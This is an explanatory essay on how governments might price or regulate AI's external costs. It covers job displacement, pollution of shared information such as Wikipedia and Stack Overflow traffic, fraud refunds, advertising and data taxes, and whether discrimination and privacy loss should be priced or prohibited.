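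A government can make unemployment insurance compulsory, so that people in safe jobs can't opt out, and can borrow to pay claims in a bad year. It still has to limit moral hazard, usually by replacing only part of a worker's pay for a limited time. American states charge employers higher contributions, up to a maximum, when more of their former workers claim benefits. This makes the contribution partly a price on layoffs, whether or not AI caused them.

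Unemployment benefits stop when someone takes a new job, even one that pays much less. Wage insurance covers part of the difference between the old pay and the new. If it covered half, the translator would receive $7,500 a year on top of the new $35,000 salary. An American scheme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade paid up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared people on either side of the age limit and found that those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total.

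Wage insurance would also reduce the loss of demand that concerns Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. If it raised the share of income that displaced workers recover from 30% to 65%, the tax in their example would fall from 30 to 15.

### Taxes on tokens, profits and shares

A token tax would charge companies for using AI, whether or not it replaced workers. A hospital that used ten million tokens to help its doctors write notes would pay the same as a call centre that used ten million to replace its staff. According to Faivre and Cen, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider taxes on tokens, computing, capital and consumption, along with public wealth funds, mainly as ways to raise and share revenue as income shifts from workers to owners of capital.

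| Charge | Does a company pay less if it replaces fewer workers? |
|---|---|
| Automation tax per task | Yes |
| Unemployment contributions based on past layoffs | Yes, up to the maximum rate |
| Token tax | Only if it also uses fewer tokens |
| Profits tax | Only if its profits fall |
| One-time tax paid in shares | No |

A 20% tax on profits takes a fifth of what a company saves by replacing a worker, but it also reduces the company's cost of doing so by a fifth. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore find that the tax does not change how much companies automate. In their model, a universal basic income would support displaced workers but would not reduce automation either. Giving workers a share of their employers' profits would reduce it slightly, because workers would spend part of that money on the industry's products. In the example with seven companies, even giving workers all the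 profits would reduce automation only from 65% of tasks to 61%.

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that generative AI companies pay a one-time tax in their own shares. Young technology companies often lose money for years and so owe no income tax, but they can still issue shares. The public would gain from the companies' success and have some say in how they operate. Bearer-Friend and Polcz hope that displaced workers would share in the profits of the technology that replaced them, and that the public, as a shareholder, would press companies to reduce discrimination. But because the public would also profit from automation, its representatives might be slower to restrain it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect lawsuits claiming that the tax is an unconstitutional seizure of property, and acknowledge a risk of corruption.

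Some critics doubt that AI taxes could replace much lost revenue. Michel argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that even a 100% rate would not cover the current federal deficit, and that development would move abroad. A tax paid in shares is harder to escape once a company has grown, but founders who expected another such tax could start their next company elsewhere.

### Illustrators and authors

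Faivre and Cen think the external cost is easier to see in the case of creators, because developers use their work without paying and then sell output that competes with it. The fall in the price of illustrations is still only a pecuniary effect. But the unpaid use can cause a real loss to society if it leads illustrators to make fewer new pictures that people would have valued or that would have been useful for later models.

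A licence fee or levy could restore some of that incentive if it paid for new work as well as old, whereas a one-time grant of shares would reward only past work. But payments spread over all the training data would be tiny. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens. If a developer divided $1 billion equally among that many tokens, the writer of a 100,000-token book would receive $6.67. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also expect licensing to bring creators only nominal sums. They intend their proposed shares to compensate the whole public, whose conversations and photographs developers have also used. They cite a 2025 settlement in which the facial recognition company Clearview AI gave a 23% stake to people whose data it had used.

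Payments for training data would also miss many of the people AI displaces. A translator whose work never appeared online would get nothing, while a retired novelist who lost no income might be paid. Public insurance for lost earnings could cover the translator, but American unemployment insurance generally excludes self-employed people, including many translators and illustrators.

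## Pollution of the information that people share

Information pollution is the harm that unreliable text and images do to everyone who uses a shared source. People spend longer checking what they read, trust honest writers less, and contribute less to the sites that everyone relies on. By contrast, a lawsuit over a false statement, such as Wolf River Electric's claim against Google, concerns harm to a particular person or company.

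Suppose an AI-written story falsely reports that a city's tap water is unsafe, and two million people each spend 30 seconds checking it. If their time is worth $20 an hour, the story costs each person about 17 cents, or about $333,000 in total. Faivre and Cen point out that such content costs very little to produce, while users, platforms and public institutions pay to check and correct it.

Fakes also harm honest writers. Suppose a genuine product review is worth $1 to a reader and a fake is worth nothing. If a quarter of reviews are fake and readers can't tell which, a review is worth 75 cents on average. Some readers may stop reading reviews, which gives honest reviewers less reason to write them.

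### How much of the web AI has written

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested 5.1 million webpages from 2019 to 2026 with software that detects AI writing. They estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages by August 2026. That share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

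Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, but on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Studying only English pages can't explain why the 10% figure is lower than Visokay and colleagues' estimate, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Both teams used the same main detector, but Visokay and colleagues added a second one for English, left out very short pages, and corrected for missed AI text and human text wrongly flagged as AI. A tax on AI-written pages would therefore raise very different sums depending on how officials counted them.

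Both figures count AI text whether or not it pollutes, so a dog walker who asks a chatbot to tidy up a webpage adds as much to the count as someone who publishes invented medical advice. AI text is also most common on sites that few others link to, at 27.5% of pages, compared with 11.6% on the best-connected sites. It may therefore make up a smaller share of what people read than of what is online.

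### Visits and contributions

Google began showing AI summaries above search results to all American users in May 2024. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German and, separately, French versions of the same articles. Most German and French readers did not yet get the summaries by default. Visits to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole drop came from there, American search visits fell by 12% to 14%.

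Larger estimates are harder to attribute to AI. According to *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, and blamed AI. A former Wikimedia chair, writing in The Signpost (2026), cites a 23% fall in visits between 2022 and 2025 but doubts that AI summaries are the main cause.

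Wikimedia warns that fewer visits to Wikipedia may mean fewer volunteers and donors (404 Media, *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*). The evidence on volunteers is mixed. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) found that among newly created, popular articles, editing fell more where ChatGPT could produce similar text. But *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026), which studied English Wikipedia's edits from 2001 to July 2025, found little evidence that AI had changed long-term trends in participation.

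The decline is much clearer at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports the figures.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

In the first six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, questions on the site fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. Some people blame the site's unfriendly moderators, but users had complained about them for years before the release, and the steep fall came afterwards.

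Little is lost when people stop asking questions that have already been answered. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* that basic questions about the programming language Python fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. They conclude that complex knowledge persists, but the share of advanced questions rose while the total number of questions collapsed. If all questions followed the Python pattern, the number of advanced ones fell from about 200,000 in 2022 to under 60,000 in 2025.

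### Trust

Evidence that AI has lowered trust in general is weaker. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people trusted work less after learning that AI had helped make it. It also cites research that found this loss of trust where people believe human and AI work are mixed, as in an online bookshop. That would hurt human authors whom readers wrongly suspect of using AI. However, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) finds that an AI label makes people think a text is less accurate but has limited other effects.

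### How shared knowledge could run down

When a programmer solves a problem and posts the answer, most of the benefit goes to strangers. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a case in which AI advises people about their own situations, so they study less and add less to shared knowledge.

Suppose programmers share 100 useful solutions, and new software makes a tenth of them obsolete each year. They have to publish ten a year to keep the stock at 100. If AI led them to publish only six a year and they kept to that rate, the stock would fall towards 60 and settle there, because only six would then become obsolete each year. But in the model, people learn less when there is less general knowledge to build on. If they published only three a year once the stock neared 60, it would fall towards 30.

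In the model, general knowledge can eventually disappear if AI is accurate enough and people cut back sharply on learning. Personal advice is then of little use because nobody understands enough to apply it. Moderately accurate AI can therefore leave people better off than very accurate AI.

The model in Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) implies that if knowledge has fallen too far, the state should ban AI agents until knowledge recovers, then permanently limit their accuracy. A patient, for example, would get worse advice today so that people would learn more medicine. The model also supports the much less drastic remedy of making human knowledge easier to pool and share.

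Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the result depends on how much people reduce their effort when AI improves, which nobody has measured. Programmers may also have moved their discussions to private chats and company websites, where the knowledge still exists but the public can't read it. Others may use the time they save to solve harder problems and publish the answers.

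AI can also add to knowledge, for example by helping scientists design proteins. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, some general knowledge survives when AI generates its own data, but the danger remains unless that data can fully replace human effort. The model is a good reason to measure what people have stopped sharing, but a tax authority can't use it to set a charge for each missing answer.

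### Why the usual charges don't fit

Information pollution fails most of the five conditions for a working charge. No measurable quantity rises and falls with the harm, because the same output can inform one reader and mislead another. For example, an AI-generated picture of a flooded street may illustrate a lesson on climate change or start a panic.

It is also hard to identify who should pay. The model's developer, the person who wrote the prompt, the site that published the picture and the platform that spread it all contributed, and some of them may be anonymous or abroad. They may be able to pay, but nobody can estimate how much each owes.

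Money could compensate people for their time, but nobody in the tap-water example would sue over 17 cents. Even if all two million sued together, they would need a law that let them sue for wasted time. An insurer can't cover the damage to public trust, because that loss belongs to nobody in particular.

### Charging everyone for the total

Environmental economists have a similar problem with fertiliser that washes off farms into a lake. They can measure the pollution in the water but not how much came from each farm. In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1988), Kathleen Segerson proposed charging each polluter according to the total pollution in the lake.

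Suppose ten farms surround a lake, the target is 50 units of phosphorus, and each unit does $100 of damage. Every farm pays $100 for each unit above the target, or receives $100 for each unit below it.

| Phosphorus in the lake | Each farm | All ten farms |
|---|---|---|
| 60 units | Pays $1,000 | Pay $10,000 |
| 59 units | Pays $900 | Pay $9,000 |
| 50 units | Pays nothing | Pay nothing |
| 45 units | Receives $500 | Receive $5,000 |

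A farm that can prevent one unit for $80 will do so, because its own bill falls by $100. If the ten farms instead split a single $100 charge, the farm would save only $10 by preventing that unit, so it would not spend the $80. Heavy rain may raise every farm's bill, but preventing one unit still saves the farm $100.

One drawback is that a careful farmer pays for the neighbours' carelessness. The state also collects ten times the damage above the target, which could bankrupt some farms. If there were thousands of farms, each farmer might doubt that their actions would change the reading.

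To apply this charge to information, a state would have to measure how much false or misleading material people see, which is much harder than counting AI-written pages. It would also have to put a price on the damage, set a target, and list the companies able to change that amount.

Suppose each of five developers had to pay $100 million for every percentage point by which the share of false pages exceeded a target. A developer would then spend $60 million on a safeguard that lowered the overall share by one point. But Visokay and colleagues' estimate of the share of text generated by AI spans a range of 1.5 percentage points. Equal uncertainty about false pages would put $150 million of each developer's bill in doubt. An election or a war could raise the share of false pages by much more, whatever the developers did, and people also write falsehoods without AI.

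### Deposits and refunds

A deposit-refund scheme avoids the need to catch polluters. In Michigan, a shopper pays a 10-cent deposit on a canned drink and gets it back by returning the can. Anyone who throws the can into a ditch loses the deposit, even if no official sees it.

A platform could take a $5 deposit for each new account and return it after a year unless the account turned out to be fake. An ordinary user would lose only the use of $5 for a year, but someone who opened 100,000 accounts to spread a hoax would risk losing $500,000. The platform would have to be able to detect fake accounts, and it would need to exempt people who couldn't afford the deposit or had good reason to hide their names.

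A state could also charge developers a deposit on each AI-generated image and refund it if the image carried a lasting mark of its origin. Officials would have to count the images and test whether the marks survived copying and editing. They couldn't collect the deposit from someone running a downloaded model on a private computer.

Both schemes reward something that people can prove. Returning a can proves that it isn't in a ditch, but nobody can prove that a statement will never mislead anyone. The deposits would therefore put a price on fake accounts and unmarked images, but not on false stories spread by real people.

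### Paying the sites that AI copies

A site can count visits from the programs that collect its pages, and an AI company can count how often its answers draw on those pages. Seets and colleagues report that bots of all kinds viewed Wikipedia pages more than 88 billion times in 2025. A charge of a tenth of a cent per view would have raised about $88 million if the bots had visited as often.

Some sites already sell access to their content. PPC Land reports that Reddit earned $36 million from data licences in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising. Stack Overflow has less bargaining power because its licence lets anyone reuse its answers if they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. Wikipedia's licence is similar. Both sites can still charge for faster or more convenient access.

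How people are paid affects what they write. *Market Design for AI* (2026) finds that AI companies' preference for representative data weakens the incentive to produce original work more than ordinary work. A flat fee per page would do little to correct this. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) finds in a model that paying creators can lead to more valuable human work and less pollution of training data, without the need to detect AI text.

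A compulsory payment can also backfire. After Canada passed a law in 2023 requiring large platforms to pay for news, Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. And paying a site doesn't necessarily bring back the volunteers who used to write for it.

### Making banks and platforms refund fraud victims

Guerreiro and colleagues include fraud among AI's external costs. Fraud is much easier to price than distrust because victims know how much money they lost. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Victims don't have to prove that the criminal used AI, such as a cloned voice, to get the refund.

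Suppose a check costs 10 pence per transfer and prevents one £5,000 fraud in every 20,000 transfers. The sending bank spends £2,000 and saves £2,500, its half of the refund, so it buys the check. If the check prevented only one fraud in every 40,000 transfers, the bank would have to spend £4,000 to save £2,500, so it would not buy the check, even though the check would prevent a £5,000 loss.

The British rule doesn't require the platform that carried the criminal's advertisement to pay. In November 2025, European Union negotiators provisionally agreed that platforms that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it should repay banks for refunds. That would give platforms a reason to act on warnings, though less reason to look for fraud themselves. Refunds can also make customers less careful, so the British rule excludes most customers who were grossly negligent.

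### Taxes on advertising

Many sites publish cheap AI text to earn advertising revenue. The economist Paul Romer has proposed taxing large platforms' revenue from targeted advertising, and Maryland has taxed digital advertising since 2022. Advertising revenue is easy to measure, but it rises with the attention a page gets, whether or not the page is true.

Suppose a 10% tax falls on the publisher, and advertisers pay $3 per 1,000 views.

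| | Reporter's article | AI-written page |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 200,000 | 200 |
| Advertising revenue | $600 | $0.60 |
| Cost of writing it | $560 | $0.10 |
| Profit before tax | $40 | $0.50 |
| Profit after tax | −$20 | $0.44 |

The tax stops the reporter's article and leaves the AI-written page profitable. Exempting small publishers might not help, because many AI-written sites are small too. The tax makes more sense as a way to raise money, which the state could spend on libraries, public archives or other shared sources.

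### Developers' interest in clean data

Polluted information also harms developers, because they train new models on text from the web. A model trained on earlier models' output can become less accurate and less varied, which researchers call model collapse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) finds that the damage depends partly on how much incentive people still have to do a task without AI.

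This gives developers a reason to pay for human writing and filter out bad text. But when a developer filters its own copy of the web, the web itself stays polluted for everyone else. A mark that made AI text easy to recognise would help every developer, so each might wait for another to pay for it.

Text that is useful for training a model can still harm the people who read it. A well-written false review, for example, may teach a model grammar but also persuade someone to buy a dangerous heater. Developers' interest in clean training data therefore gives them a reason to prevent only part of the harm.

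### The objection from free speech

A government can use a tax on misleading speech to punish its critics. In 1934 Louisiana put a 2% tax on the advertising revenue of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week, nearly all of which opposed the state's dominant politician, Huey Long. The US Supreme Court struck it down two years later. In 1983 the Court also struck down a special Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink, even though it found no sign that the state meant to censor anyone.

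A uniform tax on all tokens or advertisements gives officials less power over opinion, but it charges accurate and misleading material alike. Taxing misleading material at a higher rate requires someone to decide what is misleading. An independent panel could decide instead of a minister, but publishers might still avoid true stories that they expected the panel to judge misleading.

Governments already punish some narrow kinds of falsehood, such as a seller's claim that a pill cures cancer. A charge limited to those would be easier to defend in court. It wouldn't apply to the false story about tap water unless its author was selling something, such as bottled water.

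## Discrimination and loss of privacy

In 2023 the online tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a US government lawsuit over recruitment software that rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The government said the software had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants, so the settlement came to no more than about $1,800 each. A tax office could, in principle, use figures like these to charge every employer for the bias in its hiring software, as it would charge a mill for smoke. Getting the figures right would be difficult, but some people would object even if they were perfect. Their argument has three steps:

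1. A price permits whatever the buyer pays for.
2. Nobody may violate another person's rights for a fee.
3. The law should therefore protect rights by prohibiting violations, not by pricing them.

A mill owner who has paid the smoke tax is indeed free to make the smoke. But not every payment works in that way.

### Consent, payment and prohibition

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes three ways the law can protect something a person is entitled to. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it has to buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy it without the holder's consent if they pay its value, as set by a court or another public body. If it is inalienable, the holder can't sell it.

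| Protection | Biased hiring tool | Personal data used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Consent (property rule) | The employer may use the tool only on applicants who agree to it | The developer must leave out anyone who refuses |
| Payment (liability rule) | The employer may use the tool and pay rejected applicants a set amount | The developer may take the data and pay a set amount |
| Ban (inalienability) | The employer may not use the tool, even on applicants who agree | The developer may not use the data, even with consent |

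A rule that always required consent would prevent many useful activities. Drivers can't negotiate in advance with everyone they might hit, so accident law relies on compensation afterward. Calabresi and Melamed also imagine a town that wants to turn 1,000 plots of land into a park. Its 100,000 residents would pay $100 each, or $10 million in total, and the plots are worth $8,000 each to their owners, or $8 million in total. The park is worth more than the land, but the town won't get it if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000 each. The town can solve this problem if it is allowed to take the land and pay its assessed value.

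A developer that wants training data has a weaker case for taking it without asking than a land buyer who needs every plot. If one person in a hundred refuses, the developer can train on data from the other 99. The main obstacle to asking is the cost. At 10 cents each, contacting 100 million people would cost $10 million. Letting people opt out is cheaper, and since May 2025 Meta has trained its models on European adults' public posts unless they object. But people then have to act to keep their data out, and some will never see the notice.

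A standard payment also undercompensates some people. Calabresi and Melamed's example is a landowner who values a plot at $12,000 out of attachment to it, although the neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000. The differences can be much greater with personal data. Five dollars may be plenty for someone whose holiday photographs a developer copied, but not for someone whose new address a chatbot revealed to a violent former partner.

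Consent does little to protect applicants from biased hiring tools because someone who badly needs work may agree to almost anything. American law doesn't let workers waive their right against discrimination in advance. Calabresi and Melamed suggest that one reason for such bans is that a deal between two people may harm others in a way that nobody can value objectively. Their example is people selling themselves into slavery, which distresses everyone who has to see it. If applicants could sell their right to equal treatment, those who refused might never get an interview, and a court would have no accepted way to value that loss.

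### Prices and sanctions

*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something forbidden. A parking fee is a price and a parking fine is a sanction, even if both are $20.

A sanction makes costs jump as soon as someone crosses the legal line, whereas a price does not, according to Living Economics' summary of Cooter's article. Suppose a hiring tool passes 50% of men, and the law requires it to pass at least 40% of women, four-fifths of the men's rate. The table compares a $5 million sanction with a price of $100,000 for each percentage point of difference between the two pass rates.

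| Women who pass | Price | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $0 |
| 40% | $1 million | $0 |
| 39% | $1.1 million | $5 million |
| 35% | $1.5 million | $5 million |

An employer could spend $600,000 to raise the share of women its tool passes from 35% to 40%. Under the price, this would save only $500,000, so the employer would pay the charge and lawfully go on rejecting women. Under the sanction, it would save $5 million, so the employer would improve the tool. It would do so even if the state mistakenly set the sanction at half that amount, so the exact figure matters less than where the law sets the standard. But if the employer had only a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected sanction would be $500,000, and it might treat the sanction as a price.

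For training data, a price would be a charge on each record a developer collected, and the developer would collect any record worth more than the charge. A sanction would be a fine for using records the developer had no right to use, and paying it would not give the developer that right.

### A fine for late parents

A small sanction can encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted how often parents collected their children late. Six centres, chosen at random, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped it after week 16. The other four never had a fine.

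| Late pickups per centre each week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and can't rule out either. Parents may have worried that the centre would do something serious, such as excluding their child, until they concluded from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they faced. Or they may have thought of the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, until the fine made it a service they could buy. The fine was less than a babysitter earned in an hour, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough one would reduce lateness.

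Later evidence supports the result only in some settings. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres. Lateness again rose under a 10-shekel fine and remained high afterwards. It rose most among families who had been late most often before.

The opposite happened in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pickups at the town's 32 after-school centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, after the town introduced a penalty. The penalty rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The town had also consulted parents and explained how lateness affected staff. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell which of these measures worked, or whether lateness would have fallen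 anyway.

Laboratory experiments also give mixed results. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people to do a task. Anyone who took the money without doing the task left a partner with extra work. A fine paid to the partner made no difference on average, because it made selfish people more likely to do the task and considerate people less likely. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, considerate people became more likely to do the task.

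In an experiment in *Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira 2024), participants could take money from someone else. Charging a fee before they took anything reduced the total they took, but an equal fine afterwards had no significant overall effect. This is evidence against the idea that people are especially likely to see a fee paid in advance as permission. In an online survey that described a day-care fine, respondents said it would make them late less often.

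Small fines can therefore backfire, but don't always. The experiments also involved individuals, while a company that already weighs legal costs against profits may have little guilt for a fine to remove. The explanation based on what parents learned from the fine applies better to companies. For example, American federal law limits damages for sex discrimination to $300,000 per claimant, not counting lost pay, even for the largest employers, so an employer can estimate the most that each claim will cost.

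### Compensation is not permission

Courts routinely award money for discrimination and breaches of privacy, which seems to undermine the objection to pricing them. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains that under a liability rule, people who value an entitlement more than its holder does can take it without negotiating and then pay damages. If a company can do that with a job applicant's rights, it can in effect buy them.

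But paying for a violation afterwards is different from buying permission. An employer can't pay $300,000 in advance for the right to reject a woman because of her sex. A court can order the employer to stop, and defying that order is a further offence, however much the employer has already paid. The remedy may also take away what a company gained from the violation. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models it had developed from users' photos. Everalbum could have kept the models if it had bought the right to use the photos that way.

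This reply is weaker if the only consequence is a predictable payment. An employer that saves $2 million a year with a biased tool and pays a $365,000 settlement every five years has a strong financial reason to keep the tool, even though the law forbids it.

The claim that nobody may pay to violate a right also leaves open what counts as a violation. An employer generally can't reject a woman because she is a woman, even to save money. But if everyone takes the same test and fewer women pass, American law lets the employer defend the test by showing that the job requires it. A fire service, for example, may need people who can carry heavy equipment. The objection to pricing is therefore clearer for deliberate discrimination than for an AI tool that produces unequal results without anyone intending it, because the law already weighs such results against the employer's needs.

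### Taxing data

Faivre and Cen think privacy loss and discrimination may be unsuitable for taxation. These harms are hard to measure, since leaked data may do no visible damage until someone misuses it, and bias may show up only across many decisions. They also think pricing may be wrong in principle, because it suggests that some amount of violation is acceptable if a company pays for it. Any tax the state could realistically charge might also trivialise what the victim lost.

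This objection is hard to reconcile with their suggestion to reduce taxes for companies whose systems do well on tests of fairness or privacy. If a company with a poor fairness score owes $1 million more than one with a good score, the state has put a price on unfairness. The two ideas are compatible only if every system first has to meet a legal minimum, so that the tax reduction rewards companies for doing better than the law requires.

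*Defining the goal of a data tax* (Parsons, 2025) sets out the case for taxing companies on the volume of personal data they collect, without endorsing it. One possible aim is to reduce collection. Companies profit from knowing what people do, while those people lose privacy and become easier to manipulate, so companies collect too much. Another aim is to raise revenue. A company can accumulate valuable data for years while reporting little income, or report the income in a different country from the one where it collected the data. A single tax can't achieve both aims well, because the more it reduces collection, the less it raises.

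A tax has an advantage over consent when one person's data reveals something about others. If a woman gives a company her DNA, the company also learns about her brother, who may never find out. Her consent doesn't cover his loss of privacy, but a tax could make the company take it into account.

The volume of data is a poor measure of harm. An HIV test result may take up a few bytes, while a holiday video can take up a billion. Bills introduced in New York in 2021, which did not pass, would instead have charged companies by the number of people whose data they held. A company with data on more than ten million New Yorkers would have paid $2.25 million a month plus 50 cents for each person above ten million. With data on 15 million people, it would have owed $4.75 million a month, whether it held their email addresses or their medical records.

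A state can tax data collection and still ban companies from collecting data secretly, just as it taxes petrol and still bans speeding. The moral objection therefore rules out a tax that would replace such a ban, but not a tax on legal data collection that still harms others. The state could likewise tax hiring tools and still ban discrimination, but a flat tax would charge fair tools as much as biased ones.

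### Damages, fines and fees

Damages can replace some of a victim's losses, such as wages. They deter discrimination less reliably, because a rejected applicant may not know that software made the decision, let alone that it was biased. Even an applicant who finds out may not know whom to sue. *Mobley v. Workday* raises this question about suppliers of hiring software. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal results, which leaves more of these cases to private claimants and the states.

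Fines, like damages, have to be larger to deter violations when many go undiscovered. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for practices it bans, such as building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €700 million. That maximum will deter violations only if companies expect regulators to impose fines close to that amount.

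Regulators also need powers that a company can't avoid by paying. A regulator could make an employer withdraw a tool or a developer delete a model, just as Asnières-sur-Seine could exclude a child. Kornhauser and colleagues' results are also a modest reason to fine companies as well as make them compensate victims, because a payment to the state may look more like a punishment, and less like a purchase, than a payment to the person harmed.

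The investigators need funding. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, up to $10 million for 2026. They point to the fees that American tobacco companies pay towards tobacco regulation as a model for raising more.

Britain's data protection regulator already gets most of its money from annual fees on organisations. Since February 2025 these have ranged from £52 to £3,763, depending mainly on the organisation's size. The regulator can still fine an organisation that has paid its fee up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.
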